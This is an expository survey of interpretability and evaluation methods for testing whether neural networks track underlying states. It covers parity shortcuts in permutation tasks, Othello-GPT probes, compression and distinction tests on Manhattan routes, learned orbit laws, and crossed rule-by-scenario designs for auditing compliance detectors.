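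The networks could follow a state through 100 moves in the commutative group, where order made no difference. In the other groups, they found the right class but guessed among its members. On A<sub>4</sub>, the network put only 0.05 per cent of its probability outside the right class and divided the rest almost equally among that class's four members. A<sub>5</sub> has only one class, so knowing the class gives no information, and the network did no better than chance.

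Class size also explained the scores better than the number of classes did. A<sub>4</sub> and another group, SL(2,3), both have three classes, but each class contains four states in A<sub>4</sub> and eight in SL(2,3). When networks got the class right, they found the exact state about one time in four for A<sub>4</sub> and one time in eight for SL(2,3). Except for the octagon and A<sub>5</sub>, the table includes only networks that had learned the class almost perfectly. Some networks outside the table had not, including one trained on arrangements of five objects that got the parity right only 79 per cent of the time.

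A score near 1/*f* could have other causes, so Zhang and Li also tested the effect of order directly. They shuffled all the moves up to a given point and compared all the network's output probabilities before and after, on a scale from 0 bits (identical) to 1 bit (no overlap). Shuffling had a large effect over the first few moves. Beyond the point where exact tracking ended, the average difference was between 0.0012 and 0.0163 bits in 28 networks trained on seven groups. These networks behaved almost as if their outputs depended only on counts, although a small average difference cannot prove that order had no effect.

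Much longer training barely helped. After five million updates, a network trained on S<sub>4</sub> tracked the exact state for only nine moves. From move 17 onwards it got the parity right 99.67 per cent of the time, but in those cases it got the exact state right only 8.28 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that the training signals for telling members of a class apart nearly cancel. At move 40, the sum of the signals from different examples was only 0.8 to 3.3 per cent of their combined size. But changing the signals during training did not extend exact tracking, and Zhang and Li leave open whether the cancellation causes the problem.

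Linear probes agreed with the outputs. In the last layer of networks trained on A<sub>4</sub>, they identified the class more than 99.9 per cent of the time but the right member only 24.85 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the shuffling test, because a linear probe can miss information that a network has stored. In one network, Zhang and Li found a signal that a linear probe decoded with only 51 per cent accuracy, because the network stored it as the product of two other signals, both of which the probe could decode. Parity is especially easy to miss in this way. *PermuFormer* (2026) reports that linear probes could decode the number of out-of-order pairs in an arrangement from a model's representation of the prompt, but could decode whether that number was odd or even only later, as the model generated further tokens.

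Transformers can also learn classes that depend on order. Zhang and Li used a different training set-up, with only odd rearrangements of four objects as moves. One network learned to sort the 24 arrangements into six classes of four, which cannot be done from counts alone. Its class accuracy was close to 100 per cent up to move 20 but fell to 72 per cent by move 100. When it got the class right, it found the exact arrangement 25 per cent of the time.

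### Networks that track some of the objects

Recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and carry a fixed-size memory from each move to the next, learned differently. Zhang and Li trained six of them on A<sub>5</sub>, the group of even permutations of five objects. All six went through a stage where they were correct about one third of the time, whereas a predictor that ignored the order of the moves would be correct one time in 60.

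During this stage the networks were tracking two of the five objects. Once those two are fixed, the other three can be arranged in six ways, of which only three are even. A network that knows where the two objects are and guesses among those three arrangements will be right one third of the time. The errors supported this explanation. On average, 97 per cent of the wrong answers still put both tracked objects in the right places, compared with about 3 per cent of wrong answers picked at random. All six networks later reached about 99 per cent accuracy on the full arrangement, although one network's accuracy then fell.

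A network trained on all 120 arrangements of five objects learned to track the objects one at a time. Its accuracy levelled off near 1/24, then 1/6, then 1/2, as expected for a network that tracks one, two and then three objects. It then solved the task without going through a stage where it tracked only the parity. However, the result depended on the training settings. With a higher learning rate, the three recurrent networks of one type never learned to track two objects on A<sub>5</sub> (the 60 even arrangements), and their final accuracy was below 4 per cent.

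To test whether the networks used this partial state, Zhang and Li copied parts of the memory from one sequence into another. They first averaged the memory over many sequences for each of the 20 pairs of places. The averages differed mainly along three directions in four of the networks, and along seven in the other two. At move 50, they replaced a sequence's values along these directions with those from a donor sequence in which the two objects were in different places. The network then processed the original sequence's remaining moves.

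If the network used the copied state, its predictions should start from the donor's places and then follow the recipient's moves. Over the next 50 moves, 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of predictions did so, close to the result of replacing the whole layer's memory. When the researchers replaced everything except these directions, 89.1 to 99.9 per cent of predictions still followed the original sequence.

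In the networks with three directions, the 20 averages also lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each move permuted them much as a rotation would. Memories from individual sequences followed these rotations less closely.

Zhang and Li's theory suggests why transformers and recurrent networks might differ. A network that works through the cup game step by step only needs to track the ball. If the ball is under cup 2 and the next swap is of cups 2 and 3, the ball moves to cup 3. But a network that processes the two halves of a game separately and then combines the results must work out where the second half takes an object from each cup, because the first half could leave the ball under any of them. For parity, such a network only needs the parity of each half, because the two together determine the parity of the whole.

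Transformers can process stretches of a sequence in parallel, and Zhang and Li found no class of the ball-tracking kind in a survey of 41 trained transformers. Transformers may still be able to learn one. When Zhang and Li added feedback from each position to the next, a transformer trained on S<sub>4</sub> went through such a stage. The stage appeared again when they repeated the training from the same starting point, but not from two other starting points.

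### Between the state and a shortcut

Parity is only partly a shortcut. Unlike location in the pictures of stars and moons, it is part of the property under test, and a network that computes it correctly will get it right in any game. But computing parity doubles the network's accuracy on three cups, from 1/6 to 1/3, without using the order of the moves. The network tracks one part of the arrangement with almost no errors, but someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude that it tracks the whole arrangement with many errors.

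It is therefore more useful to ask which states a network can tell apart than whether it tracks "the state". For long games with three cups, four simple networks would score as follows, assuming that they guess whatever they do not know:

| What the network tracks | Exact arrangement right | Tells apart order-shuffled texts with different final arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/6 | No |
| Parity | 1/3 | No |
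| The ball | 1/2 | Yes |
| The full arrangement | 1 | Yes |

An order-shuffled test distinguishes the first two networks from the last two, but it cannot separate the third from the fourth because two different arrangements in the same class never have the ball in the same place. To separate those two, a researcher needs pairs in which the ball's location stays the same and the other two cups trade places. These arrangements have opposite parity, so two texts that contain only swaps cannot produce them with the same number of each move.

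Accuracy alone doesn't show which part of the state a model tracks either. A score of 1/3 can mean that the model tracks only parity when there are three cups, or only the places of two objects when the task uses the even arrangements of five. The two explanations predict different errors, so Zhang and Li checked where the wrong answers fell.

### Parity in language models

Larger transformers can learn to track the full arrangement. The models that Li and colleagues trained on three and five objects did so in one of two ways. Some used an associative algorithm, in which each layer joins neighbouring stretches of the sequence, first into pairs of moves, then fours, then eights, so that seven such layers are enough for 100 moves. Others worked out the parity in early layers and used a similar joining procedure to choose among the remaining arrangements.

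To tell the two mechanisms apart, the researchers made pairs of sequences that differed only in the first move and copied activations from one run into the other. They then grouped the pairs by whether the two final arrangements had the same parity. In the associative models, both groups gave the same pattern. In the parity models, the opposite-parity pairs showed an additional signal, which the models computed around layers 3 to 5. Order-shuffled pairs could not have shown this signal, because their final arrangements always have the same parity.

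Other measurements were consistent with this. In parity models trained on three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct arrangement a probability of 1/3, as expected if it could read only the parity. Some units of the attention mechanism, called heads, attended mainly to odd moves. The clearest example did so at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the closest match in an associative model.

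Parity models first learned the parity over the full 100 moves and only later learned the arrangement, while associative models learned both together. On sequences longer than those in training, parity models began to get the arrangement wrong while still getting the parity right. Associative models generally did better on long sequences. Even the order of the training examples could determine which mechanism a model learned. Pythia models that had already been trained on ordinary text tended to become associative, while those trained from scratch tended to rely on parity. GPT-2 models were split about evenly.

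Depth may explain part of the difference between these models and the small transformers that stopped at parity. Zhang and Li trained Pythia-style networks of different depths to track three objects. After 10,000 updates, exact tracking typically lasted 6.5 moves with three layers and 39 with twelve. The deeper networks were also larger, so depth may not be the only cause.

During training, both groups of researchers gave the network the correct state after every move, which most text does not include. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports that transformers needed this frequent feedback to learn the same kind of task from records of Python programs that shuffle variables. Success at one sequence length may not carry over to another. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers trained on arrangements of five objects learned largely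 separate solutions for different lengths.

Language models trained on ordinary text may not use either mechanism when a story names the objects. If a model works through the changes one by one, a box's earlier contents should appear in earlier layers, but Tang and colleagues found no such sequence. They suspect that models have less need to update a state when the text names each object. When an object was removed, the models tagged it, and the tag made them less likely to name that object in any box. If later events don't change the tag, a model would wrongly leave out an object that someone removed and then put back. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict several kinds of error and confirmed that the models made them.

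Researchers can also test the effect of order on images. Enlarging a picture about its centre and then moving it to the right gives a different result from moving it first. In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) recorded a vision network's activations for both resulting pictures and called the difference between the activations the order gap. He tried to predict this gap from the activation for the original picture. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the prediction is no better than predicting no gap.

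In the clearest case, a linear predictor trained directly on the gap scored 0.83. Predictors that had learned each action separately scored −0.43 when Serval chained them together, which was worse than the 0.36 scored by always predicting the average gap. The direct predictor did better in all 24 comparisons, across four vision networks. It had the advantage of seeing the results of both orders during training, but the size of the difference shows that a probe can predict the effect of order from an activation even when separately learned steps do not combine correctly. Training each step on both original pictures and pictures that had already been moved or enlarged raised the chained score from −0.43 to 0.65.

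## Different histories that end in the same state

This test pairs histories that look different but end in the same state, and checks whether the network treats them alike. For example, if two games of Othello reach the same board with the same player to move, the same moves are legal from then on. Order-shuffled pairs are used for the converse test, which checks whether the network can tell apart histories that look alike but end in different states.

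The test is based on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. The smallest machine that can distinguish valid sequences from invalid ones has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. For any two of its states, there is therefore at least one continuation that is valid from one but not the other, though that continuation may be long.

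Suppose a counter starts on square 1, at the left end of a row of five squares, and each move takes it one square left (L) or right (R). Moves off either end are invalid. The histories R and RRL both leave the counter on square 2, so they have the same valid continuations. The history RR leaves it on square 3. L and R are both valid from squares 2 and 3, so a test of one move cannot distinguish them. A test of two moves can, because LL is valid from square 3 but runs off the end from square 2.

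*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to show why checking a network's next move is not enough. In its example, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and a column is a legal choice until it is full. A predictor that ignores the discs already played and gives all seven columns equal probability is right about the legal moves in more than 99 per cent of states.

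### Compression and distinction

A network outputs probabilities, so Vafa and colleagues first had to decide which continuations count as valid for a network. They said that a network accepts a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above 0.01. They then defined two tests.

The *compression* test takes two histories that reach the same state. The network generates 30 continuations of the first history. The pair scores 1 if the network also accepts all 30 after the second history, and 0 otherwise.

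The *distinction* test takes two histories that reach different states. Some continuations are valid after the first history but not the second, and the test uses only the minimal ones, which stop at the move that separates the two states. LL is one of these for squares 3 and 2. The test has two scores:

- recall = the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second
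- precision = the share of continuations the network treats as distinguishing that really are valid only after the first history

Compression uses state-preserving pairs and distinction uses state-changing pairs. The predictor that ignores the discs has perfect compression but a distinction recall of 0.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. The state was the current intersection and the destination.

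The networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost all their preferred next turns were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time. The first network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. The networks did less well on the new tests and on a test with detours, in which the researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn. The table also includes two networks trained on Othello.

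| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes or games, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello tournaments | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
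| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Testing only one turn ahead missed much of the problem. The random-walk network had a compression score of 1.00 with single-turn continuations but 0.50 with full-length ones.

Some of the low scores may instead result from training on shortest routes. A network trained this way learns to give low probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, and distinction recall can count this as an error. Detours also take the network onto routes unlike those in its training data. This objection applies less to compression, because the shortest remaining route depends only on the current intersection and the destination.

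The scores also depend on the probability threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 0.01 to 0.0001, the random-walk network scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for precision and 0.97 for recall. At 0.000001, its compression rose to 0.99, but its recall fell to 0.11 because it accepted too many continuations.

The researchers also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people. The state was the set of arrangements that the statements so far allowed. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often gave different verdicts on the same further statement. The highest compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

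### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but not directly which player holds them.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of squares. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. To test for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

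They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, while probes with an extra layer misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, cautions that a probe with an extra layer might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. However, the same kind of probe misclassified about 25 per cent of squares when applied to an untrained network, which suggests that much of its accuracy depended on the network's training.

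Interventions gave stronger evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered the network's activations until the probe classified one square differently, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. For boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so memorising positions can't easily explain the result.

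In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). To work out whether the disc is black or white, a probe must combine this with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were up to 99.6 per cent accurate. Adding a probe's direction to the activations also changed the predicted moves as expected, reducing the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

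High accuracy could still be partly due to discs that never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes' accuracy with that of a board on which no disc ever flips, which can be filled in just by recording who placed each disc. The linear probe scored 0.99 and closed 92 per cent of the gap between this simpler board and a perfect score, so it must have captured the effects of most flips. Different networks also learn similar features of the board, as Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found when they trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

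Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the two Othello networks in the table. The one trained on random games passed the compression and distinction tests. The one trained on tournament games had a compression score of 0.00, even though probes had correctly identified the state of up to about 90 per cent of squares from its activations. A high probe score therefore did not guarantee that the network would treat two routes to the same board alike. But the earlier moves of a tournament game may indicate how strong the players are, which would make it reasonable to predict different moves from the same board.

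### Many local rules

A person following a game of Othello would update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network doing this would need as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT cannot work this way, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) traced some of what the network does instead. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 with discs already on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule applies only to that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the result. In the second half of the network, the researchers found 610 neurons that each recognised, almost perfectly, patterns that make one particular move legal. Their best guess was that the network is a collection of independent rules, though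 they could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

The network does not always need the full board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, its legal-move predictions were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than its representation of all 64 squares. Editing that representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network may use the board alongside simpler methods.

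The probes and interventions are evidence that the network has a representation of the board and uses it, while the local rules suggest how the network computes it. A network that relies on a collection of such rules still represents the board if they give the right board in nearly every game. The rules could fail in unusual positions where they conflict, but tests on random games would seldom include those positions.

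### Extrapolating from a small new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks rely on the state when they learn a new task. Their *inductive-bias probe* trains the network further on a small invented task and examines how the network extrapolates to other inputs, without reading its activations.

For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network on 100 labelled histories. They then asked it to label other histories, and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of random labels. A network that extrapolates from the board should give two histories the same label whenever they end in the same position. Let *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) be the network's label for history *x* after training on dataset *D*. Before rescaling, the two measures are:

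- respecting state = P(*m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*′)), for histories that end in the same state
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*′)), for histories that end in different states

The scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. The Othello transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. It was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal next moves (0.46) than boards with different ones (0.63), and all five types of network in the study showed this pattern. In the row of five squares, this would be like confusing squares 2, 3 and 4, where both moves are legal. When the researchers trained a Mamba network, a kind of recurrent network, to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

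These Othello results come from a narrow set of inputs. Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings of ten moves each, all reorderings of the same moves, so that a network could not succeed just by recognising which moves had occurred.

A transformer that started from random weights, without first learning to predict Othello moves, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so that training seemed to make the network less sensitive to the board. Yet the training also raised accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent on a new task, identifying which colour had more discs. The network had evidently learned something useful about the board that the two scores did not measure.

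In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain why a network might learn only some of the board well. They divided the squares into those that affect which next moves are legal and those that do not. Linear probes were less accurate on the second group, especially in deeper layers, but still better than chance.

To find out why, they split each training update into three parts. The first, which improves the prediction of the next move, helped the network learn only the relevant squares. The second comes from later predictions that draw on the current activation. The third comes from sharing weights across all positions, so that a calculation learned at positions where it is useful also runs at all the others. The last two parts helped the network learn the irrelevant squares too. Rofin and colleagues therefore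 accept that Othello-GPT favours squares that affect the next move, but show that it also learns the others.

### Two descriptions of an orbit

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not include the distance. The same search found the correct law all five times when they applied it to a simple predictor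 given the true masses, positions and velocities.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. After training, a linear readout of position from these tokens still had an *R*<sup>2</sup> of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

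Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. The result then depended on how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (*R*<sup>2</sup> about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape less well (about 0.9). The network that received more positions also made better predictions.

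A network can fail a test for Newton's forces because it uses Kepler's ellipses instead. If the sun's mass is known, the ellipse and the planet's position and direction of travel are enough to predict the rest of the orbit. But Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem, in which every sun had the same pull and the force depended only on the planet's position. They also relied on probes, so they did not establish that the networks used either description to make predictions.

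Sometimes the data are not enough to determine which law is right. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1. A pull that grows with distance, like a spring's, and one that falls with the square of the distance can produce the same orbit. The two pulls differ only at other distances, and at radius 2 the spring-like pull is eight times as strong. This ambiguity does not explain the result of Vafa and colleagues, because their planets followed orbits of many shapes.

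### When an imperfect state is still a state

A network might track the state well and still fail these tests. The compression test is especially strict because a pair scores 0 if the network rejects even one of 30 continuations. A network that wrongly rejected 2 per cent of continuations, independently of one another, would accept all 30 for only 0.98<sup>30</sup> ≈ 55 per cent of pairs. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 could therefore reflect frequent small errors in an otherwise good map.

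Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. They drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions, using real streets wherever possible. This map included streets that would have to pass over others and streets that ran in a different direction from their labels. They then added random errors to correct directions, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these directions was much closer to the real one. The network's errors were therefore more than random slips in reading out a correct map, though the comparison does not rule out a map that is accurate in most places and badly wrong in a few.

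Coarser groups of histories can also be legitimate states. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for testers with limited memory and a limited number of steps. Each group of histories that no such tester can tell apart becomes one state of a smaller system, which gives all these testers the same results as the original.

Grouping Othello boards by their legal next moves fails this standard when testers can look further ahead, because two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later. A recurrent network that merged such boards in its memory would eventually make mistakes. A transformer has access to the whole list of moves at each step, so it could merge the boards at one move and still tell them apart at the next.

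## Same text with a different question or rule

Board games and street maps have exact states that a program can check. In ordinary prose, almost any edit leaves a trace, so researchers can keep a long passage identical and change only a short text beside it, such as the question about the passage or the rule that applies to it.

### Eight questions about one list

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models lists that paired eight nouns with eight action words, in lines such as "engine: repair". They followed each list with 64 random tokens and then one of the nouns, and the model had to give the matching action. They drew new pairs for every text, so the model could not get the answer from its training or from the noun alone.

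They trained a linear probe to predict the correct action from the activation at the last token. A probe could get some answers right just by detecting which actions the list contains, or which came last. To rule this out, the researchers kept each list fixed and asked about all eight nouns in turn. The invariant-comparator bound, applied to eight texts instead of two, limits a probe that does not use the question to a score of 12.5 per cent (1/8).

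Across 16 models, the probes averaged 49.6 per cent, which is 37.1 points (95 per cent interval 24.3 to 50.3) above the limit of 1/8. The scores ranged from 11 to 98 per cent. Only the probe for Pythia-410M, the smallest model, did no better than the limit, and that model could hardly do the task itself.

Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the test on four models, using separate code, lists of four pairs and no random tokens. When they changed the noun in the question, the probes predicted the new noun's action 73.3 to 86.6 per cent of the time. The probes predicted the original noun's action 9.5 to 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent that a probe unaffected by the question would average.

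On the questions that a model got wrong, the probe's accuracy was still 19.6 points above 1/8 on average. This evidence is a little weaker, because the limit of 1/8 holds only if all eight questions count. If a model fails mostly on pairs near the top of the list, a probe that always predicts an action from near the top will score above 1/8 on those failures without using the question.

The researchers also tried to correct the models' answers by steering, which means adding a direction to the activation while the model runs. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they moved the activation away from the average for the model's answer and towards the average for the probe's. In a version of the task with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose from 32.3 to 75.2 per cent.

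The researchers also tried random directions, because any push of the same size might have disturbed the models enough to change some answers. These corrected 2 to 18 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model, while the probe's directions corrected 10 to 67 per cent. Steering also made 3 to 36 per cent of the right answers wrong. It worked less well with a fixed layer and strength. On four small models from outside the Pythia family, it then corrected at most 18.9 per cent of the errors, and even pushing towards the true answer corrected at most 37.8 per cent.

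The task only requires the model to look up a pair, since the answer is in the text. When a later instruction replaced one of the actions, or when a pair applied only within a stated part of the text, the probe's accuracy on wrong answers fell to near the baseline. The main result therefore shows that models link the question to the right line of the list, but not that they keep the list up to date.

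### Changing or deleting the rule

A similar test can check whether a system applies a written rule. Some companies use compliance detectors to decide whether a text or an action breaks a regulation. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that kept personal data for 400 days when a rule required deletion within 90. A detector flagged this as a violation, but it also did so when the rule was removed or replaced with an unrelated one.

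The researchers built a probe from the average difference between a model's activations on compliant and violating texts. They tested it on OmniCompliance, a collection of cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen compliant case scores higher than a randomly chosen violation. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from a different area. With the rule but no scenario, it was only 0.563.

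The researchers retrained the probe for each condition, so these results show that a probe can do well without the rule, but not that the original probe ignored it. The answers in this collection can largely be predicted from the scenarios alone. A word-count model scored 0.896 with the rule and 0.931 without it. A probe trained on film reviews to distinguish positive from negative sentiment averaged 0.914.

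OmniCompliance was one of seven public benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues examined. In four of them, a word-count model scored about 0.90 or higher and their probe did not clearly beat simple predictors of this kind. The shortcuts were not all in the same place:

- In AIReg-Bench, the word-count model scored 0.957 from the document alone, although human experts had supplied the labels.
- In SafePyramid, it scored above 0.90 from the rule alone and exactly 0.5 from the conversation alone, so the answer depended largely on which rule the question was about.
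- In DynaBench, it scored 0.982 when the researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the test set. When they trained it on the benchmark's own training set, it did little better than chance on the test set, so the shortcut was peculiar to the test set.

By contrast, a word-count model scored only 0.574 on IFEval, where a program checks whether each response follows the instructions.

A system that keeps its verdict after losing the rule has not made a mistake if the scenario alone is enough to give the right verdict. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, took this into account when they tested four whole general-purpose language models instead of probes. With the correct rule, the models were 90 to 92 per cent accurate. Deleting the rule changed 5 to 8 per cent of verdicts, and swapping in an unrelated rule changed 8 to 12 per cent. They then looked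 only at cases that a model had judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it, where swapping the rule changed 73 to 100 per cent of verdicts.

The models can therefore respond to a rule when the scenario does not determine the verdict. But the last figure is hard to interpret because the researchers chose cases in which removing the rule had already changed the verdict, and an unrelated rule differs little from no rule. The rate of change would probably have been high even if the models were merely unsure about these cases and easily swayed by any change to the prompt.

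Interpreting the result also depends on whether the correct answer changes. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8, on private and family life, and then whether it had violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. The models changed their verdicts in 31.0 to 58.6 per cent of cases, compared with 13.8 to 23.3 per cent when the researchers only reworded the question. The models were therefore responding to more than the wording. But an unchanged verdict is correct when the court found that the state had violated both articles or neither. The researchers regard cases in which the court found a violation of only one of the two articles as the cleaner test, because a model that follows the named article has to change its verdict.

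### Permissive and prohibitive rules

For their detector audit, Sadhu and colleagues made 208 pairs of texts from real scenarios to test whether their probe used the rule. Both texts in a pair described exactly the same scenario, but one had a rule that permitted the conduct and the other had a rule that prohibited it, so the scenario alone could not determine the answer.

On these pairs, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.502. It was slightly sensitive to the rule, giving the compliant text the higher score in 58.7 per cent of pairs, somewhat more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But scores differed much more between scenarios than within pairs, so the AUROC stayed close to chance.

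The researchers then trained new probes on the pairs themselves. A probe of the original type scored 0.736, a standard linear classifier 0.874, and a small neural network 0.887. The activations therefore contained information about the rule that the original probe had not used.

These higher scores still do not show that any probe compared the rule with the scenario. Holding the scenario fixed prevents a probe from succeeding on the scenario alone, but in every pair the conduct complies with the permissive rule and violates the prohibitive one. A probe can therefore get every answer right by detecting only whether the rule is permissive.

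### Crossing two rules with two scenarios

A *crossed design* prevents both shortcuts by combining two factors in every possible way, so that neither alone predicts the answer. Sadhu and colleagues built 200 such sets, each with two rules and two scenarios. In one set, the rules determine when a bank may apply simplified checks to a dormant account. Rule 1 sets a balance limit of $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional accounts, and rule 2 swaps the two limits. Each scenario describes an account with a balance of $2,500.

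| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule 2: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each answer, so a predictor given only the rule or only the scenario gets half of the cells right. To get all four right, a system has to find the account type in the scenario, look up the limit for that type in the rule and compare the limit with the balance.

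A predictor might also give the rule and the scenario separate scores and add them up. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> be the scores for the two rules, and *s*<sub>R</sub> and *s*<sub>I</sub> the scores for the retail and institutional scenarios. Suppose that the predictor answers "compliant" whenever the total is above a threshold *t*. To get all four cells right, it needs

- *r*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>I</sub> > *t* and *r*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>R</sub> > *t* for the compliant cells
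- *r*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>R</sub> < *t* and *r*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>I</sub> < *t* for the violations.

Adding the first two conditions gives *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>R</sub> + *s*<sub>I</sub> > 2*t*. Adding the last two gives *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>R</sub> + *s*<sub>I</sub> < 2*t*. These cannot both be true, so no weighted sum of the two ingredients gets all four cells right.

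It can still get three of the four cells right. If *r*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>R</sub> are 0, *r*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>I</sub> are 1, and the threshold is 0.5, the only error is in the cell for rule 2 and the institutional account. Getting 75 per cent of cells right would therefore not show that a system had combined the rule with the scenario. How often a system gets all four cells right is a better measure. Independent guesses would get all four right in 1/16 of sets, or 6.25 per cent.

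A linear probe can still pass this test if the network has already combined the two ingredients. It fails only if the activation stores them separately, just as it cannot work out where the ball is from a record of two separate swaps.

The results were much worse than on the 208 pairs:

| Detector | AUROC | All four cells right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from rule and scenario | 0.500 | 0% |
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
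| Best retrained probe (on Qwen3-8B) | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

On the smallest of the three models, the linear classifier and the small neural network scored 0.874 and 0.887 on the fixed-scenario pairs, but only 0.507 and 0.501 after retraining on the crossed sets. This drop would be expected if they had earlier learned only whether a rule was permissive. The crossed task is also harder, though, because it requires looking up a limit and comparing two numbers. Llama-3.1-8B could not do this when it had to answer at once, so its activations may have contained little for a probe to find.

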